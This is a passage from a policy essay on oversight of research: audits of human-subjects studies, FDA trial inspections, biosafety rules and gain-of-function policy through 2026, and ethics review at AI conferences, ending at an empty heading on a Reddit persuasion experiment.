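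An earlier paper, *Effectiveness of Human Research Protection Program Performance Measurements* (Tsan and Nguyen, 2017), found more uniform improvement, with 21 of 25 measures improving between 2010 and 2016 and none declining. The yearly audits may well have caused some of this, since a facility that learns it has lost 50 forms can improve its filing. But the VA audited all its facilities, so here too there is no unaudited group for comparison.

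The Department of Veterans Affairs could perhaps have targeted its audits better. Nguyen, Brooks and Tsan (2014), in *Human research protection programs and the Department of Veterans Affairs*, compared facilities on 12 measures that differed by the size of their research programmes. Facilities with large programmes performed worst on six and best on none, a pattern that would justify risk-weighted sampling.

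The count of four unapproved studies is probably the least informative figure, because officers audited the studies on their lists, which could omit unapproved ones. Tsan and Puglisi think unapproved research is hard to hide and eventually comes to light. They cite an investigator at Southern Illinois University who in 2016 injected himself and at least 17 other people with a live herpes vaccine, without IRB approval or informed consent. We can't infer from that one discovered case how many others remain hidden.

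### Missing signatures and harm

Tsan and Puglisi distinguish concrete harm to research subjects, which is physical or psychological injury, from dignitary harm, which is a violation of someone's right to decide for himself or to keep his affairs private. On this view, a doctor who enrols a veteran in a trial without asking him does him dignitary harm, even if the drug cures him.

A missing signature is evidence, but not proof, of dignitary harm. The VA count includes a lost consent form as a fault even if the patient had agreed after a long conversation, and it counts a signed form as compliant even if the patient had not understood it.

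The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Informed Consent in the Department of Veterans Affairs Human Subjects* shows how much an audit's results depend on how noncompliance is defined. The inspectors estimated that 31% of the 361,042 consent forms on file broke the rules. Of these faulty forms, 97% lacked a witness's signature, and a likely reason was that IRBs had approved some versions of the forms with no space for one. About 3,300 forms, or 0.9% of the total, were faulty only for other reasons.

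Measuring concrete harm is harder. The VA figures count events such as deaths and hospital admissions if an IRB judged them serious, unexpected and at least probably related to the research. There were 285 of these events in the 12 years, and the audits recorded four deaths from them up to 2020. This count comes closer to what people care about, but it leaves out side effects that the consent form had predicted, and a study with 1,000 patients counts the same as a study with ten. It also depends on researchers reporting what went wrong, so concealing an injury makes the figures look better.

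### FDA inspections of trial sites

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell, inspects trial sites partly to find out whether it can trust their data. Seife (2015) reports in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* that inspectors typically spend several days at a site. They check that researchers followed the plan, obtained consent and had IRB approval, and may compare a doctor's notes with the data the doctor sent to the company.

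The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007) reported that three quarters of FDA inspections in fiscal 2000–2005 were routine surveillance, generally of trials that had already finished. More of the agency's inspections verified data than focused on protecting subjects. Inspecting a finished trial may protect future patients from a bad drug, but it can't help the people who were in the trial.

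They also reached few sites. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Management Issue 7* estimates the share at 1% for the whole period. The FDA could not calculate the rate itself because it had no complete register of trial sites, so the inspectors general worked from an NIH registry.

The FDA grades each inspection, and its worst grade, "official action indicated", means that the violations justify regulatory action. In fiscal 2013 about 2% of 644 site inspections got that grade. Hayes (2025), in *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance*, reports that FDA officials studied 2,386 inspections between 2017 and 2023 and found that 0.3%, or about seven, got it. Notices of possible violations also became less common.

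These numbers are weak evidence of a long decline. Glick, a management adviser who has campaigned for data audits, says that auditing cut serious deficiencies in trials from 12% to 6% between 1977 and 1989. But CenterWatch, a trade publication, reports that the FDA found serious problems at trial sites 348 times between 2000 and 2005. If those all came from the 2,856 site visits in that period, the rate was back at 12%. The rates also depend on the type of inspection. The 2017–2023 study covered routine inspections that the agency requested while reviewing drug applications, and inspectors following up complaints are likely to find more problems.

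Penalties were rare. CenterWatch reports that the FDA disqualified investigators 26 times in those six years, about once for every 13 serious findings, and disqualified their data twice. If the agency had inspected 1% of sites at random, a researcher with a serious violation would have had about one chance in 1,300 of being disqualified. By Becker's condition, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,300 times the gain to deter the violation. The real deterrent was probably somewhat stronger, because the FDA tends to inspect trials that matter to a drug's approval and usually ignores data from a site with the worst grade.

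The FDA's research inspections of all kinds rose from around 650 in fiscal 2021 to over 1,000 in 2024, according to *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FDA reported 681 inspections of clinical investigators and 71 of IRBs in fiscal 2023.

### Violations that the journals left out

An audit can find a serious violation and still change very little. Seife, a journalist at New York University, investigated whether doctors who read about a trial would learn what the FDA had found there. He used public records requests, web searches and the agency's warning letters to collect documents on 421 inspections that received the FDA's worst grade. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101. He could link specific violations to 57 published trials.

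The FDA had cited researchers for false information in 22 of the 57 trials, and for failures of patient safety, consent or oversight in 30. The trials produced 78 journal articles, three of which mentioned the problems. For 59 of the articles, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, which usually left time to disclose the violations. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged them.

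In one trial comparing two chemotherapy treatments, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function. The first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison for fraud and criminally negligent homicide, but none of the articles from the trial mentioned any of this. Checking the consent forms would not have revealed the danger either.

In RECORD 4, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, eight of the 16 sites that the FDA inspected got the worst grade, for faults that included discarding medical records. The agency judged the entire study unreliable, but the study's readers were not told. In a trial of a different blood thinner, apixaban, a site in China had apparently altered patient records. Excluding that site made the drug's apparent reduction in deaths statistically insignificant, though excluding 23 other suspect Chinese sites as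 well made it significant again. Published articles kept using the full data.

Seife could study only the cases that the FDA had failed to black out, so his 57 trials are not a representative sample. He also points out that some researchers may have quietly removed the bad data before publishing. We therefore can't use the 4% to estimate how often journals mention violations in general, but it shows that even very serious findings can stay in an agency's files.

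Readers learn little from the FDA because it treats the identity of an affected trial as confidential commercial information and does not normally notify journals of its findings. In Brazil, the auditors put their reports online, and neighbouring mayors reacted where local radio could spread the news. Seife wanted the FDA to post serious findings in the public trial registry, and he wanted journals to make authors disclose them. Either change would make a bad inspection more damaging for a researcher without requiring more inspectors.

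### Who inspects the boards

Regulators also audit IRBs retrospectively. The fullest account is the Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), which examined how OHRP and the FDA oversee about 2,300 boards. OHRP completed 88 inspections in fiscal 2010–2021, two thirds of them after an allegation, and in an average year it reached less than 1% of the boards it oversees. It completed one routine inspection in 2018, one in 2019 and none in the next two years. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections, nearly all routine, and reached roughly 13% of the organisations with boards each year.

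Neither agency selects boards at random. Both sensibly consider how much research a board reviews, but they rely on the boards' own figures, which OHRP does not verify. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined total for each, so each board appeared to review as much research as all eight together.

The FDA gave its worst grade in 4% of inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken a rule in 52% of its routine ones. The FDA's figure covers only violations that justify regulatory action, while OHRP's covers any breach. FDA inspectors look at up to three studies, whereas OHRP sends eight to ten people, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. A more thorough audit finds more violations, so a low rate may reflect a limited inspection as much as good compliance by the boards.

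The most common faults cited in the FDA's more serious letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP's findings included faults closer to the purpose of review, such as consent forms that did not explain the risks properly and approvals given without enough information. The FDA restricted the work of only eight boards, OHRP restricted none, and two organisations closed their boards after inspections.

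*Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a July 2026 brief from the American philanthropy Arnold Ventures, calls these inspections a box-checking exercise and warns that a board could pass while approving studies that put patients at unreasonable risk. In 2009, GAO reported the results of a more revealing test. Its investigators sent a plan for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, which have no tie to an institution that conducts research, and one approved it. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, but the test examined the boards' judgment, which inspectors can't assess by reading minutes.

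For-cause inspections can address more substantive problems, but slowly. A trial called SUPPORT, run at 22 hospitals from 2004 to 2009, kept premature babies at either a higher or a lower oxygen level, both within accepted guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. OHRP began inspecting the lead university in 2011. In 2013, four years after the trial ended, it concluded that the board had approved consent forms that omitted foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. OHRP paused its enforcement while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and it was still finishing that guidance in January 2023.

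According to GAO, the FDA calculated in 2024 that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times the current number. The agency also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years, with no fixed schedule for the others. As of its latest updates, from 2024, GAO had closed none of its four recommendations but counted two as partly addressed, including the one to find ways of measuring whether boards protect people.

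### A simulation of random laboratory audits

The simulation by Barnett and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its low audit rates, leaves prior review out altogether. Each of its 100 laboratories has an effort level, *e*, between 1 and 100. When a laboratory tests a false idea, its chance of wrongly declaring the idea true is

0.8 / (1 + 0.2*e*)

The false positive rate is 5% at the starting effort of 75 and 67% at an effort of 1. Lower effort also leaves time to test more ideas, so careless laboratories publish more. In every round, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies a productive laboratory, sometimes with a slightly different effort level.

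In the simulation, auditors periodically choose one laboratory at random from those that have published at least 50 papers and have never been audited. They close it if its rate of false findings is in the worst third. The audited laboratory, its parent and its children each raise their effort by five points. An audit every 75 rounds covered 1.35% of papers, which was enough to prevent a collapse in quality in most runs.

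Barnett and colleagues then changed the assumptions one at a time, using the 1.35% rate:

| Change to the model | Runs that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Auditors never close a laboratory | 90% |
| Effort rises by 1 point after an audit | 100% |
| Effort rises by 10 points after an audit | 9% |
| Effort does not rise after an audit | 0.4% |
| All laboratories start at an effort of 50 | 0% |

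Closing laboratories was therefore unnecessary in the model, as long as people improved anyway. A large improvement backfired because the reformed laboratories published too little to compete. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use the 1.35% figure, because Barnett and colleagues concede that real laboratories may already be in that poor state, in which case far more audits might be needed.

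The model also assumes that auditors can identify every false finding in a laboratory's history, though adding random errors of about 20% did no damage. Laboratories with no connection to an audited one never react in the model, so it leaves out the fear of being audited next that the Brazilian lottery seems to have created.

Barnett and colleagues' cost estimate of $15.9 million needs a correction or at least an explanation. They assume that one auditor, paid $105,000 a year, can audit ten papers a month. At that rate, auditing 1,824 of the 94,000 papers that NIH funding produces annually would cost about $1.6 million. Their estimate matches a month of work on each audited paper. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up and running the audit system.

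Even if the model is right about laboratories, it covers only false findings. Researchers can injure subjects, or leave subjects' addresses on an unprotected laptop, and still publish an accurate paper.

### The comparison that is missing

The low fault rates at the VA and in FDA inspections might reflect good work by IRBs, the effect of the audits, conscientious researchers or undemanding checks. The figures can't separate these explanations or show what would happen if researchers started without approval, because an IRB had normally approved the research first.

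Tsan and Puglisi agree with Hamburger that nobody can run an experiment that randomly assigns comparable projects to IRB review or no review and counts the harm in each group. Besides the legal obstacle, they point out that there is no agreed way to measure protection, and that past abuses arguably make it unethical to do research on people without objective oversight. They suggest a large comparison of past studies instead, but it would be expensive, and the reviewed and unreviewed studies would have to be alike in other respects.

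An experiment to test whether audits can replace approval would need one group of studies that register, start at once and face random audits, and another that waits for a board's approval. Two more groups, one with both checks and one with neither, would show what each check contributes. Like the proposed Chicago experiment, this one could use exempt research. Someone other than the auditors should measure the results in the same way in every group, as Olken's engineers did with the roads. Otherwise the audited studies would look worse because the audits had found problems that went unnoticed in the other groups.

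The VA recorded about 0.66 serious unexpected events per 100 studies over the 12 years. If dropping prior review doubled that rate, an experiment would need roughly 3,500 studies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Nobody is likely to run drug trials this way, and injuries in surveys are much rarer. For studies like the sociologist's, it would make more sense to count more common problems, such as nurses who wrongly believed their answers were anonymous and address files that anyone could open.

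## Gene-engineering rules that combine approval, notice and exemption

Under US rules, some biologists who alter genes must wait for approval, while others can start the same day. NIH introduced these rules, the NIH Guidelines, nearly 50 years ago for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA and can replicate in a living cell. Any institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research must follow them in all its gene engineering, whoever pays for it.

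Each institution must have an institutional biosafety committee, the laboratory counterpart of an IRB. The committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, and they represent the surrounding community. In the current version of the Guidelines, NIH (2024) sorts experiments into six categories:

| Category | What the researcher needs before starting | Example |
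|---|---|---|
| III-A | Approval from NIH's director and the local committee, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| III-B | Approval from NIH's science policy office and the local committee | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin |
| III-C | Approval from the local committee and every other authority responsible for the trial | Testing a gene therapy on a volunteer |
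| III-D | Approval from the local committee | Altering the genes of a bacterium that causes human disease |
| III-E | No approval, but she must file a notice when she starts | Creating modified mice that need only the lowest level of containment |
| III-F | Nothing | Buying modified mice that somebody else created |

The notice category resembles HHS's 2011 plan for surveys, since the biologist files a form and starts at once. But the committee then reviews every form, whereas HHS would have had universities audit a small sample. If she describes her work honestly but puts it in the wrong category, the mistake goes undetected only until the committee reviews her form. A short delay before review should do little harm if she chose the category correctly, because experiments in it need only the lowest of four containment levels.

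### What moves an experiment up

A laboratory that buys modified mice does not have to file anything. If it creates its own, it must notify the committee, and it must wait for approval if the mice need more than the lowest level of containment or carry a gene drive. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so it could spread through a wild population.

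For microbes, the level of review depends mainly on the agent's risk group. Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults, while Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. Altering an agent in Group 2 or above generally requires the committee's prior approval. So does growing more than ten litres of a modified culture, often even when the organism is harmless, because a spill would be larger. The level of review also depends on the purpose of the work. A study of the 1918 influenza virus normally goes to the local committee, but one designed to make the virus resistant to an effective drug would go to NIH's director or another federal agency.

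Most of these features are fairly easy to check. A biologist can look up a risk group or measure a volume, which is simpler than judging whether a leaked survey could "reasonably" harm a nurse. But NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and warns that a combination of genes may be more dangerous than any of the organisms they came from. The researcher makes the first assessment, and the committee checks it before she starts only if she has classified her experiment as needing approval.

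An experiment can also fit two categories. If one of them is III-A, III-B or III-C, the stricter rule applies. But an experiment that fits both the exempt category and III-D or III-E is exempt, which gives a researcher who doesn't want to wait a reason to look hard for an exemption.

After a violation, NIH can cut off funding for the project and for the institution's other gene research. It can also require its own approval for every such project there. Klitzman and Appelbaum suggested a similar penalty for researchers who fail an audit, but NIH can impose it on a whole university, including laboratories that did nothing wrong.

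### Texas A&M's unreported infections

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a serious fever. In April, three more researchers there tested positive for exposure to the Q fever bacterium, the Dallas Morning News (2007) reported. Both bacteria are select agents, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates as potentially severe threats to public health, under rules separate from the NIH Guidelines. A laboratory needs authorisation before working with them and, according to Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*, must report incidents within seven days of discovery.

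The university reported neither incident in time. The Sunshine Project, a watchdog group in Austin, exposed the failure by requesting the university's records under public information law. The records showed that officials had known about the *Brucella* infection and had not told the CDC, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. The university reported the infection in April 2007, a year after doctors had confirmed it. The timing suggests that the records request prompted the report. A university official said that its policy at the time had not required it to report mere exposure to Q fever, but the university gave no reason for the delay over *Brucella*.

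The CDC inspected the laboratory and on 30 June 2007, about 16 months after the infection, ordered it to stop all work on select agents. According to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, a CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension. Investigators then spent four days on campus. The Sun Journal reported that some high-safety experiments seemed to have taken place in rooms authorised only for storage.

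In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest fine so far for breaking the select agent rules. The suspension had lasted seven months, and the university's president hoped the payment would help end it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). The rules allowed fines of up to $500,000 per violation. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* reports that an HHS official counted more than a dozen violations, so the government could have sought over $6 million. The university had originally proposed paying $10,000, while most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*.

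Until then, fines had given the university little financial reason to report the infection. Its biodefence centre had an $18 million federal grant, and a $50,000 fine would have been about 0.3% of that. Prompt reporting might have brought inspectors to the laboratory a year earlier. Officials may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as confusion or embarrassment.

The evidence was in the university's own files, and a random audit could have found it if the auditor had asked for health records as well as laboratory paperwork. But about 350 facilities had authorisation to use select agents, and at an audit rate of 5% most of them would have gone years without a visit. According to a newspaper report that UTMB, a medical university in Texas, keeps online, by July 2007 the CDC had learned of just 15 exposure incidents at all these facilities since 2006. That count probably missed other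 cases, given that a laboratory with federal authorisation and a large federal grant could leave four unreported, although accidents may really have been that rare.

### The 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens

*Brucella* and Q fever rarely spread from person to person. Governments worry more about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, because an altered virus that escaped could start a pandemic. The harm would be widespread and irreversible, so the government reviews such research in advance, but someone still has to recognise which projects need review.

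The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued in May 2024, largely left that first step to researchers. Its Category 1 covered experiments that combined a listed agent or toxin with a listed outcome, and its Category 2 covered work that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.

For Category 1, a researcher compared her project with both lists. If it used a listed agent and she could reasonably anticipate a listed outcome, she had to declare this in her grant proposal, and the funding agency made the final decision, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*. Checking the list of agents was quick, but predicting the outcome was harder, particularly since life sciences research can produce unanticipated results, as the policy acknowledged. If she failed to declare a project, her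 university or the agency had to spot the omission.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### What the 2025 executive order changed

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order gave officials 120 days to write the policy and required them to increase accountability through enforcement and audits.

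It also raised the penalties. Every federal life-science grant or contract would include a term allowing the government to revoke current funding immediately and bar the offender from further life-science funding for up to five years. The government could treat a researcher's violation as her employer's, so a whole university might lose its funding. Recipients would also have to agree that their compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government.

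In June, NIH told everyone it funded to search their own work for dangerous projects that the agency had missed. Grantees had 13 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. NIH also said it would accept no requests for exceptions if a project met the definition. A researcher who reported such a project could therefore expect to lose her funding, at least for a while.

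The following month NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. Most of these used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system. The group also cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

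OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post giving NIH's account. The agency had asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list every project that might meet the definition, and the staff had "inappropriately" removed the ones they thought did not. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. By this account, the pause was a precaution, and NIH had not yet decided that the studies were dangerous. Microbiologists objected that the pause covered methods that laboratories had used safely for more than 40 years, according to ASM, their professional society.

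### The rules in December 2026

The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research meets the definition if it aims to produce one of seven outcomes, produces one or has a substantial risk of producing one, and the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might lead to such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous research, and agencies may fund it if a new independent federal body finds that it does not meet the full definition.

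Researchers still classify their own work first, but they must now do so in writing for every federal life-science proposal. A university official certifies the application, and the funding agency reads the researcher's statement if it is considering the proposal. Each year, the federal review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements that deny any dangerous research.

This gives random sampling a formal place in the rules for some of the riskiest research in biology. But the sampling supplements prior review, as Edgar and Rothman wanted for research on people. The 25% is a maximum and there is no minimum, so the review body could audit only a few statements or none.

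The policy has some large gaps. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern.

As of early December 2026, much of the system is unfinished. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating the review body and 17 November for agencies to issue guidance, though another passage gives agencies until mid-January, when universities must also have their own review committees. No agency appears to have published its guidance. The suspension that began in 2025 remains in force until the guidance and the review body are in place, and it also covers potential dangerous research. Forty projects were still on hold in September, about half on tuberculosis, according to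 Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The 2024 NIH Guidelines still govern ordinary gene engineering, but NIH plans to replace them as well. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all research with biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### Honesty under a five-year ban

Whether the new penalties encourage honesty depends partly on how much a researcher loses by answering honestly. Suppose her project needs federal review, which would delay it by six months, and the review body audits the full 25% of statements. By the deterrence condition, the penalty for a false statement must exceed four times the gain, so it must be worse for her than a two-year delay. A five-year ban is easily enough. It would still be enough if auditors recognised only half of the false statements they examined,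 which would raise the threshold to a four-year delay.

If her five-year project is prohibited, she loses all of it by telling the truth. To deter her from lying at the same audit rate, the penalty would have to be worse than losing 20 years of such work. A five-year ban could be that bad for someone with several federal grants, but not for someone with only this one. The ban therefore gives researchers good reason to accept a review, but much less reason to admit that their work is forbidden.

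This calculation leaves out the agency's reading of the proposal, which should catch prohibited work if the researcher describes it openly. It also leaves out the university, which as her employer can be held responsible for her violation. Its officials therefore have a strong reason to read her statement carefully before certifying it, but if they discover a problem after the work has started, they have the same reason to keep it quiet.

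Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise the result and report it, she faces the same maximum ban as someone who lied. The agency can choose a lighter penalty but does not have to. Judging by the Brazilian audits, the threat of a ban may not make her much better at recognising danger.

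The wording gives her limited help. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of this research, has said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to the article that Huxiu republished. A researcher can't reliably predict how a project will be classified if NIH's own staff can't agree, and in the 2025 dispute over tuberculosis, the agency's reviewers and one of its most senior officials disagreed about which projects belonged on the list.

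A researcher who fears a penalty for guessing wrong can declare every doubtful project or move to a safer field. Too many declarations would create a backlog at the review body, which already has a target of 90 days per review. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research into infectious disease. ASM also expects the policy to weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

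There is no good evidence on how often heavy penalties lead scientists to conceal things. Texas A&M stayed silent when fines were usually small, so concealment can happen without large fines, but one case cannot show whether larger fines would have made it more or less likely. The 2025 suspensions probably discouraged candour more than the fines did, because researchers saw flagged projects, including some that agency experts considered safe, stop for over a year.

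It would help if researchers lost much more by staying silent than by reporting promptly. The government could promise that a researcher who reports an unexpected result within 24 hours will keep the rest of her funding, even if the dangerous part of the work has to end. The 2026 policy contains no such promise. Adding one would cost little, and the government could still impose the full ban for deliberate false statements.

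NIH's draft biosafety policy relies on public disclosure instead. In a summary of the changes, NIH (2026) says that institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website and tell the agency if a researcher had worked without the committee's approval. Under this rule, the Sunshine Project could have read about a reported infection without a records request. But the rule covers even minor accidents such as mouse bites, and some laboratories may report fewer of them if every report goes online. Publishing reports also cannot reveal unreported infections.

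### What the tiers leave to the researcher

The NIH tiers solve much of the problem that IRB critics complain about. A biologist who makes an ordinary modified mouse does not wait behind someone who wants to clone a toxin gene, and NIH's director considers only the few experiments that might make a disease harder to treat. The draft policy would go further by letting a single committee member approve certain low-risk work that now needs the full committee. But its list for this quicker review also includes some modified organisms that now need only a notice. If approval had to come first, researchers who can now start immediately would have to wait.

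The tiers handle unforeseen experiments less well. Any experiment that fits no other category defaults to the notice category, so a new and dangerous kind could begin before the committee has read the form. NIH admits that its Guidelines "will never be complete or final" and relies on researchers' judgment to fill the gaps. A tiered scheme for AI experiments would have the same problem, probably more often, because the field changes faster.

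Exempt work is the hardest to check because it leaves no entry in the register. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) sensibly tells researchers to register an experiment if they are unsure of its category, but this does not help when a researcher wrongly feels sure an experiment is exempt.

Suppliers' records could reveal some of these experiments, because many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The 2025 executive order told officials to strengthen the rules for how those companies screen purchases. A university that compared its DNA orders with its biosafety register might notice that a laboratory had bought part of a dangerous pathogen's genome without filing anything.

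## Ethics checks on AI studies that are already finished

Many AI researchers face their first outside ethics check only after they have finished the work and submitted a paper to a conference. A team that tests a model on exam questions, for example, has no human subjects, so it does not need IRB review. Biologists who alter genes usually deal with a committee before they start or soon afterwards.

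Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Three of the most selective, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have added ethics checks to peer review, in which other researchers read a submitted paper and recommend whether to accept it.

### From checklist to ethics reviewer

Under the current NeurIPS handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors must attach a checklist to every paper, covering subjects such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Answering "no" to a question is typically not a reason for rejection, because the organisers want authors to be candid about the weaknesses and possible harms of their work. Authors who did research on people must have gone through their institution's process, such as IRB review. If no formal process exists, a review by colleagues is enough.

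A reviewer who sees a serious ethical problem can flag the paper under one or more of eight headings, including improper research on human subjects, privacy and consent, safety and security, and deception. The paper then goes to ethics reviewers, who comment on the risks and suggest remedies, and the authors can reply. If the violation is obvious, as in a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, the reviewer can skip this step and alert the person in charge of the paper's review.

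Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs, who run the selection, can do so in extreme cases, however good the science is. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that this is rare and that the ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process". In past cases, the rejected authors received guidance and were invited to revise and resubmit their papers. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors can choose whether to publish the ethics review.

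NeurIPS can also impose harsher penalties. It can investigate a paper at any time, even after publication, and if it finds a violation it can revoke the publication, inform the authors' employers and pass their names to other conferences. It asks people to report violations to a hotline, so these investigations are closer to for-cause audits than to random ones.

An ethics reviewer works mostly from what the authors have written. If the sociologist left the unlocked laptop out of a paper on her nurse survey, nobody would have a reason to flag it. Reviewers also flag papers that have no real problem. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for ACL Rolling Review, a service that reviews computational linguistics papers, attribute a substantial number of wrong flags to reviewers who noticed a missing section or an incomplete checklist. At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness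 and accountability in computing, the programme chairs first confirm that a flagged concern is real, and may then bring in reviewers who know the subject.

### What authors changed after a flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) investigated whether ethics flags change the research. It used ICLR because the conference publishes every submission and its reviews, even for rejected papers. Of the 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had an ethics flag. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

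Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. The team searched for later public versions of these papers and confirmed 446 matches by reading each pair. They then found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
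| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as the data or the experimental design | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of the resubmissions, the authors had not visibly changed the research. In the other 17%, they had made changes such as removing identifiers, adding safety tests or introducing consent.

We can't treat the 83% as the share of authors who ignored a real problem, because Nishi and colleagues recorded what changed, not whether the flag was justified. They also found later versions of only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of the flag, which would be a large effect that the study could not detect. The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors may have changed more, since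 they still needed the reviewers' approval. But some of the changes in the 17% may have had nothing to do with the flag.

### Why a rejection has little force

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case that reviewer gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so the authors had more to gain from satisfying the reviewers who had technical criticisms.

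Only three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip. Three people are too few to represent the whole field, but their remarks are consistent with the review histories.

A conference has leverage over authors only while they want something from it. Once it rejects their paper, they can send it to another conference, where new reviewers may not notice the same problem. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to seek out a paper's earlier reviews, because these might reveal who wrote it. Authors can also post the paper online, which NeurIPS allows even before it decides. Rejection on ethical grounds therefore delays authors by some months and loses them some prestige, which is a small penalty in Becker's terms.

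By the time anyone reads the paper, the authors have usually collected their data and run their experiments. If they copied people's private messages without permission, they can still delete the messages or restrict access to them, but it is too late to ask first. Repeating the study properly might take a year, much longer than the afternoon it takes to add a paragraph about its limitations.

### Carrying flags forward

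Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors who resubmit a paper to tell the new conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at this disclosure. The ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier review, so it could not prejudice them.

Some authors would not disclose that their paper had been flagged. ICLR's flags are public, so another conference could check authors' statements against them, though matching papers would be imperfect because authors often change titles and co-authors. The new conference would need NeurIPS's help to check for papers that NeurIPS had flagged.

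The second proposal would require authors to make an ethics submission before they submit a full paper, so that reviewers could object while the authors could still change the data collection. This is a form of prior review and, like other forms, it would make everyone wait. Conferences would also have to read plans for many projects that never become papers. It might be more practical to require early submission only for studies that experiment on people or act on systems outside the laboratory.

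Conferences could also use their leverage to see the evidence behind a paper. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers who claim a highly capable model is safe enough to release should have to publish the tests behind the claim or, if that would be dangerous, show them to a confidential panel. Researchers who could do neither would have to weaken the claim. They would choose which of these three levels applied, but reviewers could overrule them, which addresses the problem of misclassification. The panel's work would resemble an audit of the evidence, but not of how the researchers treated people.

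### The Reddit persuasion experiment

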